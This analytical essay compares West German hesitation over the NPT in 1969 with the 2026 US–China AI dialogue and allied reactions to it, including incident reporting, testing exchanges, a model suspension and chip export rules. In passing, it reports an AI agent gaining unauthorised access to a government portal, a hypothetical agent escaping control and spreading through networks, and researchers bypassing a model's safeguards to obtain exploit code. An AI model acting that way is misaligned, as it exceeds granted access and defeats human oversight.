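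Nixon then told officials to leave the Germans alone, and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, passed on the order. Kissinger (1969), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 6*, wrote that there should be no efforts to pressure other nations to follow suit, "in particular the Federal Republic of Germany". In the list of decisions he had drawn up after the meeting, Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, more bluntly ruled out any hint of "heavy-handed pressure or arm twisting". Both documents also say that ratification would not widen American commitments abroad, so Nixon was not offering Bonn a larger guarantee either.

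Despite the order, Nixon still wanted a German signature. On the same day, 5 February, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 13* (1969) commissioned a review of how the United States could influence key countries to sign or ratify. Goroku argues that restraint was a way of winning Bonn over. Nixon wanted to give the Germans time to agree among themselves, and his officials feared that pressure would turn the treaty into an issue in the September election. Nixon also blamed Kennedy and Johnson for neglecting the allies' views and wanted to repair relations.

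Soviet complaints that Washington was doing too little suggest that officials obeyed the memorandum forbidding pressure, although a president can issue such an order and still let a visiting German know what he expects. In April a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasili Kuznetsov, told Secretary of State William Rogers that the main responsibility for West German accession lay with the United States. In May Premier Kosygin wrote to Nixon, angry that he was not using his influence. If Nixon had been pressing Bonn in secret, he would have had strong reason to tell the Soviets.

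On 11 April Günter Diehl, the West German government's spokesman, cited the lack of American pressure as an important reason why Bonn had plenty of time to obtain clarifications. Hughes (1969), in *FRG*, reported this to Rogers on 30 April, a week after the cabinet had postponed its decision again. Hughes concluded that the new American attitude had given Bonn leeway, but he also blamed the delay on Kiesinger's habit of putting off decisions, the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the coming election.

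Hughes had become more sceptical of Bonn's objections. Bonn had seemed satisfied on most of them at one time or another, yet its politicians kept raising them. He thought some of these politicians were using technical arguments to cover an opposition based on nationalist feeling and the votes it could win. Even Brandt had not pushed very hard for the treaty in the April cabinet meeting, because the Social Democrats were not sure that fighting for it would help them in the September election.

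The main official obstacle was still the Soviet claim to a right of intervention under the UN Charter. In February Moscow offered to treat West Germany like any other party to the NPT, but would not give up the claim. Kiesinger asked Nixon how he could persuade the public to accept the treaty while the claim stood. The public may have been easier to persuade than he suggested. In a West German poll that March, 43 per cent supported the treaty and 29 per cent opposed it, and supporters outnumbered opponents even among CDU and CSU voters. Opposition from politicians in his own party was probably a more immediate problem for him.

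Bonn also gained some leverage that spring. The Soviet Union would not ratify until West Germany had signed. Washington then proposed that the two superpowers complete ratification together, partly to stop Moscow from disputing the American interpretation of the treaty afterwards. As a result, Bonn could hold up the treaty by not signing.

In June Kiesinger decided not to sign before the election. An American review in July found that the policy of restraint had kept the treaty from seriously damaging relations with Bonn, but had not brought a signature any closer. Pressure under Johnson had not produced a signature either, although West Germany's delay without pressure, which Hughes had warned of, lends some support to the case for coercion.

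### Brandt's reasons

Hughes had predicted in April that a strong result for the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats would make an early signature much more likely, while an absolute majority for the CDU and CSU might strengthen opposition to the treaty. Because he made this forecast five months before the election, it is better evidence that domestic politics mattered than an explanation devised afterwards would be.

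On 22 September, six days before the election, Brandt told Gromyko that the next government would sign the treaty and would not insist that the Soviet Union ratify first. The Social Democrats and Free Democrats then formed a coalition without Kiesinger's party. In October, before the new government took office, Brandt's closest adviser, Egon Bahr, gave Kissinger a timetable for signing.

The most telling change concerned the Soviet claim to a right of intervention. Kiesinger had wanted a satisfactory assurance from Moscow before he signed. Brandt, his successor as chancellor, dropped this condition and moved the question to separate talks with the Soviet Union on renouncing force. He did so although Moscow had not conceded the point, and his decision can be explained without a new American threat.

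Brandt wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, a policy that became known as *Ostpolitik*. The Soviet bloc saw West German membership of the NPT as one sign that he was serious, along with accepting Poland's western border and ceasing to isolate East Germany. Goroku adds that Brandt hurried to sign in November partly so that he would be a signatory when the European Community's leaders met in The Hague in December. He planned to ask them there to agree on a common Euratom position for the talks with the IAEA.

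The new West German government still needed assurances from Washington. A delegation took its remaining questions there from 29 to 31 October, and the Americans assured it that they would not cut their troops unilaterally. The Germans said that they could join the treaty only if NATO, or a system with similar guarantees, continued to exist. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, Rogers (1969) asked permission to issue a statement reaffirming the American commitment, which the new government wanted for its debate in parliament. He told Nixon that the statement "in no way adds to our existing international commitments".

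These assurances helped. Brandt could use them against the CDU and CSU, which attacked the treaty from opposition, and they addressed a fear he shared. But they do not explain very well why Bonn signed in November rather than in the spring, because Washington had already given most of them to Kiesinger. In April 1969 Nixon had told the NATO allies that American troops in Europe should stay at their existing level, but Kiesinger still put off the decision two months later.

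A threat from the Johnson years might in principle have taken effect only under Nixon. Nixon did not repeat it, but West Germany still depended on American troops, and politicians often remember a warning after the person who gave it has gone. Several remarks by West German leaders support this possibility. Bahr wrote in mid-1968 that Bonn could not realistically hold out against combined pressure from East and West, and he worried particularly about straining relations with "our protector, the United States". Brandt feared that nobody would stand by West Germany if it refused the treaty. "We remain alone," he said. Kiesinger himself conceded in 1969 that "there is of course nothing you can do against a superpower".

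These remarks are good evidence that dependence limited what Bonn could do, but weaker evidence of a delayed threat. Kiesinger had already said in 1966, more than a year before Rostow met Barzel, that West Germany could not reject a non-proliferation treaty. Bahr worried that all of Bonn's allies would sign and leave it isolated, and Brandt had favoured a treaty in principle since at least February 1967. None of them said that the Americans would withdraw their troops. If fear of a withdrawal had influenced Bonn throughout, one would also expect it to have signed when that fear was greatest, in 1967 or after Rostow's warning, rather than after Nixon had promised to keep the troops.

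Few leaders in Bonn thought West Germany could stay out of the treaty forever, probably because it depended on the United States. It signed when it did because the government changed. If Kiesinger had stayed chancellor, West Germany might well have signed a year or two later, perhaps after more concessions. That would have been a success of sorts for American influence, but not one that could be credited to any particular threat.

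West Germany did not try again to build a nuclear weapon after its project with France and Italy collapsed in 1958. Bonn was therefore not building a national arsenal when Rostow warned against one, and we can learn little from its continued restraint about whether the warning worked. This also makes it unclear what nuclear ambitions the United States "thwarted," as Gerzhoy's subtitle claims it did.

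West Germany still had the means to make a bomb after it signed. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years its power stations could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. By 1976 the country had seven power reactors operating and twelve under construction, and it could both enrich uranium and extract plutonium from used fuel. Brandt had given up a legal freedom and accepted inspection, but the treaty was much easier to sign because West Germany kept its nuclear industry.

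## The US–China AI dialogue and how allies have reacted

In 1966 American and Soviet negotiators worked on rules for nuclear weapons while West Germany waited to see the text. Sixty years later the United States and China began talks on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), again without America's allies. They have agreed on much less than Washington and Moscow did. By late November 2026 Washington and Beijing had put two measures in writing, a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The evidence for three further understandings was mainly statements by President Donald Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

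| Understanding | Basis | Still undefined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Separate American and Chinese texts of September 2026 | What the talks should produce |
| A channel for AI incidents | The same two texts | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| An exchange of methods for testing AI models | Bessent's speech of 10 November | What each side would share |
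| Human control of military AI | Bessent's account of the leaders' meeting on 19 November | Which decisions, and how much control |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks of 20 November | Almost everything |

### How the dialogue began

On 21 July, Reuters reported a plan for an official US–China dialogue on AI, according to Asia Times (2026). Four days earlier, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai. Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race. Asia Times expected the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Trump met Xi Jinping in September, so commercial interests were involved from the start.

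Neither leadership liked the idea of restricting AI. Trump dismissed fears that AI might threaten human existence as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Each side apparently suspected that the other would gain from restraint. But outsiders, including the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, were urging them to talk, according to Infostart's Hungarian report *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

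The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Chinese and American economic officials met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before Xi's state visit. In a statement carried in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry described the AI agreement as one result of those talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade negotiations, would run the dialogue and had held a first session. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also reported this session during the visit. Some later news stories wrongly described the round planned for November as the first.

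This origin matters to allies because they have no seat in US–China trade talks. An ally with worries about AI would normally take them to the State Department or the Pentagon, but the Treasury leads this dialogue. The AI agreement also came in a package with tariff cuts. Neither government is known to have made one conditional on the other, so this is not linkage, but a trade dispute could still disrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

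### The American and Chinese texts

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", as The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) reported. Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House the same day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two sides still reached some agreement on AI, and the White House published its account late on Friday, 25 September, followed by the Chinese State Council on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com quotes the AI passages of both accounts.

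| | White House | Chinese State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
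| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts match closely, and both are consistent with the commerce ministry's end-of-November deadline for the next exchange. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the announcement by China's official news agency, Xinhua, lists the same two measures and adds nothing of substance.

The most visible difference is the name, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". Researchers usually reserve that term for future systems far more capable than any human, but the White House uses it for all AI. The dialogue therefore covers much more than its American name suggests.

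According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House claimed that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese text does not use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and called for further discussion of the terminology. This discrepancy is a reason to check American claims about what Xi has accepted against the Chinese account, even though the word itself matters little.

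The United States and China promised only to exchange views and set up a means of communication. Neither accepted a limit on its AI systems and, unlike the NPT, neither text places a duty on any other country. An ally can reasonably ask where the AI talks are heading, but it has lost nothing through them so far.

### The incident channel

Some commentators likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Such a channel is useful in a crisis only if both sides know when to use it, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. Infostart reports that the two sides had earlier discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that reached the level of national security. That threshold would exclude minor failures, but someone would still have to decide when an incident had reached it.

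Bessent has suggested that the dialogue might cover procedures for dealing with autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. He also mentions the danger that AI could help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain cyber and biological weapons.

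Third countries have an interest in which incidents the channel covers. ChinaTechNews.com reports that in June an agent made by the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a government portal in Australia, an American ally. Washington would have no reason to report such a case to Beijing if the channel covers only incidents that endanger China or the United States, but it might have to if the channel covers any serious loss of control. The Australian government would presumably want to be told first and to have a say in how much China learned.

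The channel could also help an ally. If a Chinese AI agent escaped its developers' control and spread through Japanese networks, Beijing might warn Washington, which could pass the warning to Tokyo. How quickly it could do so would depend on whether Washington and Beijing had agreed to keep their messages confidential, which neither of the published AI passages covers. Secrecy about a spreading AI system could do an ally more immediate harm than the secrecy of 1966 did to Bonn.

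In September the governments also announced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This measure is separate from the AI channel, though the two could be confused. CBS News found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

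### Bessent's speech on testing

On 10 November, a week before the leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. His prepared remarks went beyond the September texts. A Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted them to exchange practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

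Developers test a model before release partly to find out whether it can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks, and whether it stays within its limits. In an exchange, the two governments could describe their general testing methods, share the tests themselves, or tell each other how particular models performed. Describing methods would reveal little, but sharing results could show a rival what an American or Chinese model can do, which the rival might exploit. Bessent's phrase "best practices" suggests an exchange of general methods, and he said only that he expected it to happen.

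Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Reuters recalled that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent was therefore promising cooperation on safety from an administration that still saw AI mainly as a race.

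### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. Ng describes warm gestures between the two men and unresolved disputes over technology. Analysts quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, thought that new American curbs on AI chips would test the truce.

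Bessent made the most specific claim about AI afterwards. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both these remarks and Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

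The Chinese account supports Bessent on the general principle, but in the words Rediff quotes, Xi did not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, since leaders often say more in private than they publish. But another government could not hold China to the commitment based on one television interview with an American official.

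Bessent's two sentences also set different limits. The first covers every military decision that AI makes, which could include a minor one about moving supplies, while the second covers only major actions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments would still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Human participation could mean that an officer approves each strike. It could also mean that an officer approves a plan in the morning and can stop the system, but lets it choose targets all day, so that the machine makes most of the decisions.

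Even an officer with full authority may simply follow the system's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments defined which decisions must stay in human hands. He said China's armed forces wanted AI to help them decide and act faster than their opponents. Checking the recommendations takes time, so this aim is in tension with the principle Xi endorsed. Neither government has explained publicly how it would monitor compliance.

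On 20 November, back at the White House, Trump made a broader announcement, saying that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), which carries a report by the US public broadcaster NPR. The report calls the announcement a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. It also says that growing technology outages in the United States had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. The outages may have given him a domestic reason to sound more cautious.

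Two months earlier Trump had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". What he says has changed since then, but he has not accepted rules in general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he rejected global regulation at the APEC summit, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. VOA quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Taken together, his statements welcome rules made by two countries but reject rules made by many, the only kind in which allies have a voice.

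In September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance. But he said that the United Nations should have the central role, even though China has agreed to bilateral talks. A central role for the UN would give other countries a formal place, and it would also suit China, which has more support there than in any group of rich democracies.

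The VOA and KJZZ reports on the Shenzhen meeting describe what the leaders said but not a formal session of the AI dialogue. Bessent had expected the meeting to advance the dialogue, and it may have done so, or officials may have planned a separate session before the end of the month.

### The three leaders' declaration

Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on 19 November. It was the first meeting of all three, and it produced a "peace declaration". Many allied reactions that might seem to concern AI were about this meeting.

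The declaration has four points, which Mediafax's *Declarație comună după întâlnirea trilaterală Trump* sets out from the full text published by Xinhua:

1. The three countries will work to reform the United Nations.
2. They intend to supply more refined petroleum products.
3. The International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction, and states should respect the immunity of one another's officials.
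4. Nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the three will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

None of these concerns AI. It was initially unclear whether the leaders had issued the declaration jointly or China had issued it alone, as HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* reports, citing the British newspaper The Guardian. The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on ‘Peace Declaration’* reports that both Xinhua and the Kremlin released it, which makes a purely Chinese text unlikely.

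The fourth point is closer to what Kiesinger called "atomic complicity" than anything in the AI agreements. In it, three nuclear powers, two of which wrote the central articles of the NPT, again propose to discuss how to keep nuclear weapons from others. They set no date and name no country. Euronews' *Trump leaves China without meeting Kim Jong-un* (2026) points out that the declaration does not mention North Korea, whose nuclear weapons threaten two American allies, South Korea and Japan. It also describes concern across Asia about the summit.

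Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The newspaper writes that Trump's trip raised fresh questions among American allies about his closeness to Xi and Putin. It also quotes Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, who said "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer" about the leaders' pushback against international courts and norms.

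### Merz and the "Yalta format"

The sharpest allied response came the same day from Berlin, where Chancellor Friedrich Merz was hosting the "Coalition of the Willing", a group of countries that support Ukraine. Some European politicians had worried beforehand that Trump, Xi and Putin would hold a "Yalta 2.0". They feared American concessions to Moscow over Ukraine and a new division of the world into zones of influence, with no Europeans present (News, *Germany’s Merz says ‘Yalta format’ cannot bring peace in Ukraine*, 2026).

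Merz took up the comparison after his meeting, saying that "a Yalta-style format will not bring peace" and insisting that negotiations could succeed only with Ukraine and Europe. He gave each delegation a piece of the Berlin Wall, calling it a symbol of what the 1945 conference had stood for. The German news report *Ukraine-Gipfel* counts 44 delegations and describes him as wanting peace in Ukraine first and understandings on European security afterwards.

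Merz objected to a way of negotiating and demanded, fairly politely, to be included. He did not say that the three-way summit in Shenzhen had divided Europe, and he called it mainly a "photo op", as translated in Daily Sabah's *Merz calls Trump-Putin-Xi summit 'photo op', dismisses 'Yalta format'*. He also welcomed the American attempt to start new negotiations with Russia and hoped to work as a team with Washington and Kyiv.

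President Emmanuel Macron of France played the meeting down further. He said the declaration did not reorganise the world and was not his idea of "Yalta", according to tportal's Croatian report *Merz povukao povijesnu paralelu*. He thought the gathering in Berlin, where NATO Secretary-General Mark Rutte was also present, mattered more for Europe's security. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine supported the demand that Europe take part in all negotiations and thought Washington now understood why.

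Euronews' *European leaders reject 'Yalta 2.0' for Ukraine* (2026) likewise presents the European response as being about Ukraine. Two days later the alarm had faded. The political correspondent Jorge Liboreiro called the summit's outcome a "nothingburger" in Euronews' *Europe shrugs as Trump's Yalta knockoff flops* (2026).

Like Kiesinger, Merz was a Christian Democratic chancellor who objected to great powers deciding things without Germany. His reference to Yalta also has a precedent in Strauss, who called the NPT a "super-Yalta" in 1967. The parallel is limited, because Strauss was attacking a treaty about a technology and Merz was talking about a war and Europe's borders. Merz's words show that the memory of Yalta is still strong in German politics and that a chancellor will use it against great-power talks he distrusts, but they are not evidence of what he thinks about the US–China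 AI dialogue.

The Europeans also had access to the Americans on Ukraine. Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner were in Berlin with Merz and Zelenskyy while Trump was in Shenzhen. The Europeans could raise their objections with the envoys in person before any settlement existed, although that does not prove the objections changed anything.

### What allies have said about the AI talks

The accounts of the AI dialogue by Berkowitz, The Straits Times, VOA and Yeni Şafak quote American and Chinese officials, and in VOA's case an analyst and a member of Congress, but no allied government. They also contain no statement on the dialogue by the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, which is not a formal US ally. These governments may have commented elsewhere or in private, so the lack of quotations does not show that they have been silent or that they approve.

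Allied governments had reasons to say little in public. A government that complained about a dialogue on AI safety could look as if it opposed safety. The agreements are also so vague that it is hard to say what anyone would lose from them. Kiesinger could read the treaty articles he was protesting against, but allies do not yet have a comparable text for the "joint guardrails". In November 2026 European leaders also had a more urgent worry in Ukraine.

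The Asian Age reports a concern among smaller countries that the three powers could shape decisions about those countries' security and economic interests without them. This concern might extend to AI, but the report ties it to the three-way summit, whose declaration did not include AI. Taiwan had a more direct reason to worry, because in Shenzhen Xi warned Trump to "do the right thing" about the island or risk major setbacks in relations with Beijing.

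It is unclear whether Washington briefed its allies on the AI talks, either before or after. They knew talks were coming, since Reuters had reported the plan two months before the September summit and Bessent described his aims in public nine days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Trump also saw allies in Manila on his way to China. KJZZ reports a trade agreement with Thailand from that stop but mentions no discussion of AI.

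In 1966 Bonn knew that talks were taking place but was not consulted. To be consulted today, an ally would need to know what Washington meant to offer on testing or incidents before the offer reached Beijing. Such a briefing could easily leave no public trace. A friendly public statement from an ally would not show that it had been consulted either, since Brandt made one in January 1967, after Washington had withheld information from Bonn the previous autumn.

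At his briefing on 20 November Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. Allied governments that want such investment may have found this more alarming than the guardrails, because it would restrict them and Washington could impose it without China's agreement.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit of large economies on 14 and 15 December. It will be held at a resort near Miami owned by Trump's family, and Britain and Canada are among the countries attending, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). That preview mentions AI only as a topic at a university forum a few days earlier. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, cited unnamed sources in July who said the Americans were cutting back the G20's own agenda and treating the summit as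 a setting for the two presidents. If the presidents announce details of their AI guardrails there, several allied leaders will be nearby, and it should become easier to tell whether anyone had shown them the text beforehand.

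## Which US–China AI agreements allies would read as collusion

American allies' reactions to a US–China AI agreement will depend partly on how much they already rely on American technology. The most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, run on specialised chips in large data centres, and most customers use them over the internet. Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States more than 75 per cent, according to Dada's opinion essay *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites an EU finding that the bloc depends on outside suppliers for over 80 per cent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

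Part of this dependence is a choice. Most European businesses put productivity and performance ahead of full control over their AI and data, according to Francesca Musiani, a French researcher quoted in Raconteur. But Europeans could not quickly replace the American systems even if they wanted to. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research centre, said that the French developer Mistral had "fallen far behind" in two years and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity.

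A chip keeps working after delivery, much as a reactor keeps running on the fuel already inside it. But when an American company runs a model on its own servers, customers can lose access within hours, as happened in June 2026.

### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer networks. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even the company's own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern.

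The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but British citizens lost access just as Chinese citizens did. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, while keeping its older models available.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in making the danger look small, but it named the models, so others could check the claim.

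Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

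The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but it alarmed Europeans. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Konrad Rieck, a computer scientist in Berlin, concluded that Europe needed its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could build a competitor to Mythos, and wanted it to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Semafor's *US' Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reports that European leaders united in calling for the continent to have its own frontier models.

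### The November chip rule

On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they may not import. According to BIS (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue with Beijing. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

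Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, sets out the main terms:

| Destination of the advanced chips | When the seller needs an American licence | Main exemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A data centre anywhere in the world | It provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo | Computing used only to recommend products or content |
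| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Always | Certain US-related companies |
| The United Arab Emirates | Always | Deals involving only pre-approved entities |

Twelve million units is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between linked sites. It may need to ask what its other customers are doing, because the computing power a Japanese company uses to train a model for a Chinese one can count towards the total. If the centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the chip seller knows of a forbidden use.

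The rule also covers chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need American permission if it later starts renting their computing power to restricted customers. Centres already serving such customers above the limit had 90 days to obtain a licence. Washington thus claims authority over who uses an American chip years after it was sold.

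For most allies the burden is moderate. Data centres in allied countries may still buy American chips, and licensing is a concern only if they serve large Chinese customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Israel fares worse under a separate part of the rule. Its designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as "authorized", so those without an earlier approval face immediate trouble getting chips from manufacturers. BIS can also add countries to the list of those that always need a licence.

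Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia had all built plans around American chips, though only Thailand is a formal American ally. *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expected new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. He thought the rule would also hurt telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects that wanted to own their chips, while those that rented from an American cloud company would suffer less. The exemption therefore favours American companies over local competitors in the same country.

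Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and exploring "trusted access" for its companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" while his colleagues negotiated with Washington. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* also reports a bank's worst-case estimate that the rule would cut Malaysian growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027.

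### Whether Washington was seeking consent

In June Washington put pressure on Anthropic by restricting exports of its Fable 5 model. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, when he lifted the controls, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models for testing, though it had already cooperated on such testing for nearly two years. The order probably gave the government more leverage in these talks. Anthropic's rival OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the administration had approved.

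None of these accounts mentions a demand on an allied government. Europeans lost the models because of a dispute between Washington and an American company, and no concession of theirs could have ended the suspension. In this respect the suspension resembles the troop cuts of 1967. But it has made future threats more credible, because allies now know that Washington is willing to cut off access and can do so in an afternoon.

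The November rule comes much closer to leverage over other governments. Under the rule, according to The Vanguard USA, Commerce is to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions or additions to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. That ties a penalty to a government's behaviour more openly than anyone in Washington tied troops to the NPT.

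Singapore and Malaysia responded quickly. On 17 November Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies there used their chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The same day a Singaporean minister and an American official agreed to work on continued access for Singapore's users. Malaysia promised to tell data centres not to serve firms that Washington had blacklisted. The rule was only part of the reason, since Singapore had already worked with American officials on an inspection in June 2025, and a scandal over chips allegedly diverted to China had embarrassed both countries.

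Washington wanted help in keeping computing power from China, not acceptance of a bargain with China. Josh Gilbert, an analyst quoted by CNA, thought the rule might give Trump a "fresh bargaining chip" for his meeting with Xi. If so, Southeast Asian companies were bearing the burden of giving Washington leverage over Beijing. But nothing the two governments announced after Shenzhen suggests that Trump offered to relax the rule.

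### The complicity charge applied to four agreements

Kiesinger's charge applies only when rivals act together on a shared interest and their allies bear a burden they have not accepted. Any US–China agreement on AI would probably meet the first condition. Whether allies would call it collusion depends on the burden and whether they had a chance to object. Of the agreements below, only the incident channel exists.

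| Agreement | Who bears the cost | Who could object in time | Likely allied response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channel | Mostly nobody, unless Washington withholds a warning | Allies who see the reporting rules beforehand | Ask for the same warnings |
| Shared testing standards | American and Chinese developers first, then smaller ones elsewhere | Governments and companies that see a draft | Help write the tests, or keep their own |
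| Limit on training that also binds others | Countries that are behind | Allies whose help the superpowers need to enforce it | Bargain for access, or refuse to enforce it |
| Pact to deny frontier systems to third states | Every country outside the pact | Perhaps nobody | Build their own systems and retaliate |

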